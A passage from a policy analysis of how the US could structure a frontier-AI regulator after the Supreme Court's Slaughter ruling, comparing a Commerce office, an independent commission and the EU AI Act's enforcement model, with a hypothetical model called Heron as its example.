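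Slaughter had said it was vital for the Court to preserve the FTC's independence, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The majority replied that agencies insulated from the president don't escape politics, and often become more dependent on Congress. It also argued that voters need to know whom to hold responsible when an agency uses its power badly.

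The Court suggested that the Federal Reserve might be an exception because of its history, but an AI commission would have no comparable history. Ballotpedia reports that on the same day the Court voted five to four to let Fed governor Lisa Cook keep her job while her case continued. The Court also noted that offices that only investigate and provide information to help Congress might not hold executive power at all.

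Sunstein accepts that Congress probably can't make an AI commission independent, and suggests that a president might publicly promise to fire its members only for cause. No court could enforce the promise, but breaking it would hurt the president politically. Custom now gives a separate agency little protection. Trump fired an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without giving a cause.

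A separate agency would still have some advantages. Its head would not report to a secretary who promotes exports, and Congress and the public could follow its budget more easily. A president who wanted to spare a favoured developer would have to pressure the agency directly, whereas under the July FRONTIER Act the commerce secretary could overrule the Under Secretary without involving the president.

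In *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), the law firm Gibson Dunn expects the ruling to make policy more volatile from one administration to the next. That matters to developers because they plan training runs and data centres years ahead. If a new president replaced every commissioner in January, Heron's successor might have to meet a different standard from the one its developer had designed it for.

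*Slaughter* therefore weakens the case for a separate regulator, which would now offer much less additional protection from political pressure. It doesn't strengthen the case for Commerce, which is as political as before because the president could always remove the secretary at will.

### How the EU divides enforcement

The European Union divides enforcement of its AI Act among the European Commission, the Commission's AI Office and institutions in the member states, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). Germany's government chose its existing telecoms and energy network regulator as the main national authority, while Spain set up a dedicated AI agency.

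If Heron's developer sold it in Europe, the AI Office would oversee the model itself. If another company built Heron into a hospital triage product, a national authority would normally oversee that product. The Act does not generally require the government to approve a general-purpose model before release.

EU lawmakers set different starting dates for these rules, and in 2026 they postponed the high-risk duties through Regulation 2026/1744.

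| Rules | When they apply | Main enforcers |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Since February 2025 | National authorities |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with Commission fines possible since August 2026 | AI Office |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2026) | Mostly national authorities |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2027) | Mostly national authorities |

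The delay is evidence that many of the institutions were not ready. Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline to name their authorities, and technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The Commission cited both problems when it proposed the postponement in November 2025. Prabhakar and colleagues likewise conclude that the Act needs coordination, adequate capacity and finished standards to work.

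The rules for general-purpose models, which a central office enforces, started on time. The timing alone doesn't show that one office works better than 27 countries, because the two sets of rules differ in other ways. There are far fewer model developers, and they could follow a voluntary code of practice while they waited for standards. The timing is also weak evidence of how well the AI Office can test a model like Heron.

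The EU's AI Office has a conflict like Commerce's, since it is part of a European Commission department that also supports European AI development. The EU has shown that lawmakers can give an office inside a larger body strong powers over developers, but it is too early to tell whether the office will use them against a European company.

The most useful feature for the United States is the division of work between models and their uses. If the FDA judged Heron's medical use and a central office tested the model itself, the two would need a legal right to share results. Otherwise the FDA might not learn that Heron's safeguards had failed.

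### Building independence into a Commerce office

Congress could give a Commerce office some of the advantages of a separate agency. Until the 1980s, the same part of Commerce both promoted and controlled exports. In 1985 Congress required a separate Under Secretary for export controls, whose office became BIS. An AI office could be similarly separated from the trade promoters, but both would still be under the secretary, and Secretary Lutnick himself signed the June letter to Anthropic.

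More people could also have a say in who leads the office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the commerce secretary alone would choose the Under Secretary for AI, whereas the president appoints every other Under Secretary of Commerce and the Senate confirms them. Senate confirmation would delay the start but make it harder to appoint someone unqualified or too close to a developer. Congress could let an acting head begin writing the rules while the Senate considers a nominee.

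A fixed term would add a little more stability by making it normal for an official to stay on when a new president arrives. The president could still fire the official early, a power the Court in *Slaughter* described as compatible with fixed terms. The FAA, also inside a cabinet department, has had this arrangement for decades. Its administrator has a five-year term, but Michael Whitaker left after about 15 months, when Trump took office in January 2025.

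Congress would have to specify who takes over after a firing. Under the law that created the CFPB, the deputy director acts as director in the director's absence. In 2017 Trump instead installed his budget director under a general law on vacancies, and a federal judge refused to stop him. A statute for an AI office should state that its succession rule overrides the general one.

Lower-ranking officials might be able to have stronger job protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court did not decide whether Congress can still protect "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official. Earlier cases allowed this protection for some officers with limited duties and no power over policy. The Under Secretary would write binding rules and so would probably not qualify. A chief evaluator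 who only tested Heron and reported the results would have a better claim, although the ruling has put even civil-service protections in some doubt.

Congress could go further and put the evaluators in a body that reports to Congress, as GAO does. The Court said that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. Such a body could publish its view of Heron whatever the president thought, but it couldn't punish the developer for refusing access. Commerce or the Justice Department would have to enforce the duty to cooperate, so the evaluators would still depend on the president's officials whenever a company refused.

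For a separate commission, the Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules and supermajority votes. If decisions required four of five votes, the president's party would normally need at least one vote from the other party. A deadlock would keep Heron off the market if the law required approval before release, but would let it go on sale if the law allowed release unless the commission blocked it. The president could also cause a deadlock by firing two members and leaving their seats empty.

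Protected funding would guard against a hostile Congress more than a hostile president. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve rather than from annual appropriations, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In February 2025 its acting director, who was also Trump's budget director, told the Fed that the bureau would take nothing for the next quarter. Congress later cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half. If an AI office had guaranteed fees, the law would still need to require it to spend them on testing and set a minimum number of evaluators or examinations.

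*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, relies less on job protection. The functions it proposes could all go to Commerce or be split among several agencies. A standing team would examine each developer's safety practices, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks, while other officials tested the models. Examiners would rotate between companies and face limits on taking jobs with developers they had examined. These rules would make it harder for a developer to win over its examiners, and the president's power to fire agency heads wouldn't affect them.

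ARI would also involve judges early. An emergency order against Heron would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The order would stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit. Federal judges serve for life, so they could provide some of the independence that commissioners lost in *Slaughter*. But they could only stop an improper block, not make a reluctant secretary issue a necessary one.

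The whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and GAO would review each part before then. This answers Justice Gorsuch's worry in *Slaughter* that once Congress has given the president a power, it may need a veto-proof majority to take it back. With an expiry date, Congress can end the power by not renewing it. The drawback is that developers opposed to testing could end it by blocking renewal.

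An expiry date would also let Congress start with Commerce and reconsider a separate agency later. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a bipartisan commission of officials and outsiders, like those that followed the Cold War and the attacks of September 11, to work out the government's role and how it should organise itself. Baird wants some steps, such as requiring embedded independent reviewers, taken right away, before the commission reports.

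The simplest safeguard is to require officials to publish their reasons, which would work in Commerce or a separate agency. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. If the secretary blocked Heron against the evaluators' advice, the law could require the secretary to explain the disagreement publicly, with secrets removed, and send the full version to Congress. Developers and journalists could then check whether a rival with similar results had been treated the same way.

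The duty would have to cover decisions not to act. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts usually refuse to review an agency's choice not to enforce a law, so a secretary could protect a favoured developer by ignoring a bad report. Congress could require the secretary, within a week of receiving a warning about Heron, either to restrict the model or to publish the reasons for leaving it on sale. If the secretary did neither, a court could order a decision but could not dictate which one.
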